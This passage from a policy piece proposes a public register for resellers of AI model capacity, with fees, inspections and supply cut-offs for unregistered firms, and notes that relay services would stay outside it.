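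A public register would be a modest start. Resellers above a certain size would register, pay a fee and accept inspections, including enquiries from test customers. Upstream providers could sell wholesale capacity only to registered firms, so losing registration would cut off a reseller's supply, a stronger threat than most fines. The fee should pay for the inspectors, because income from penalties is too uneven. For example, the Applied Materials fine was almost three times the export-enforcement office's funding for the 2025 fiscal year.

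Registration would not cover the relay services, because they would not apply for it. But it would give developers and cloud companies a simple test for which resellers' accounts to close.
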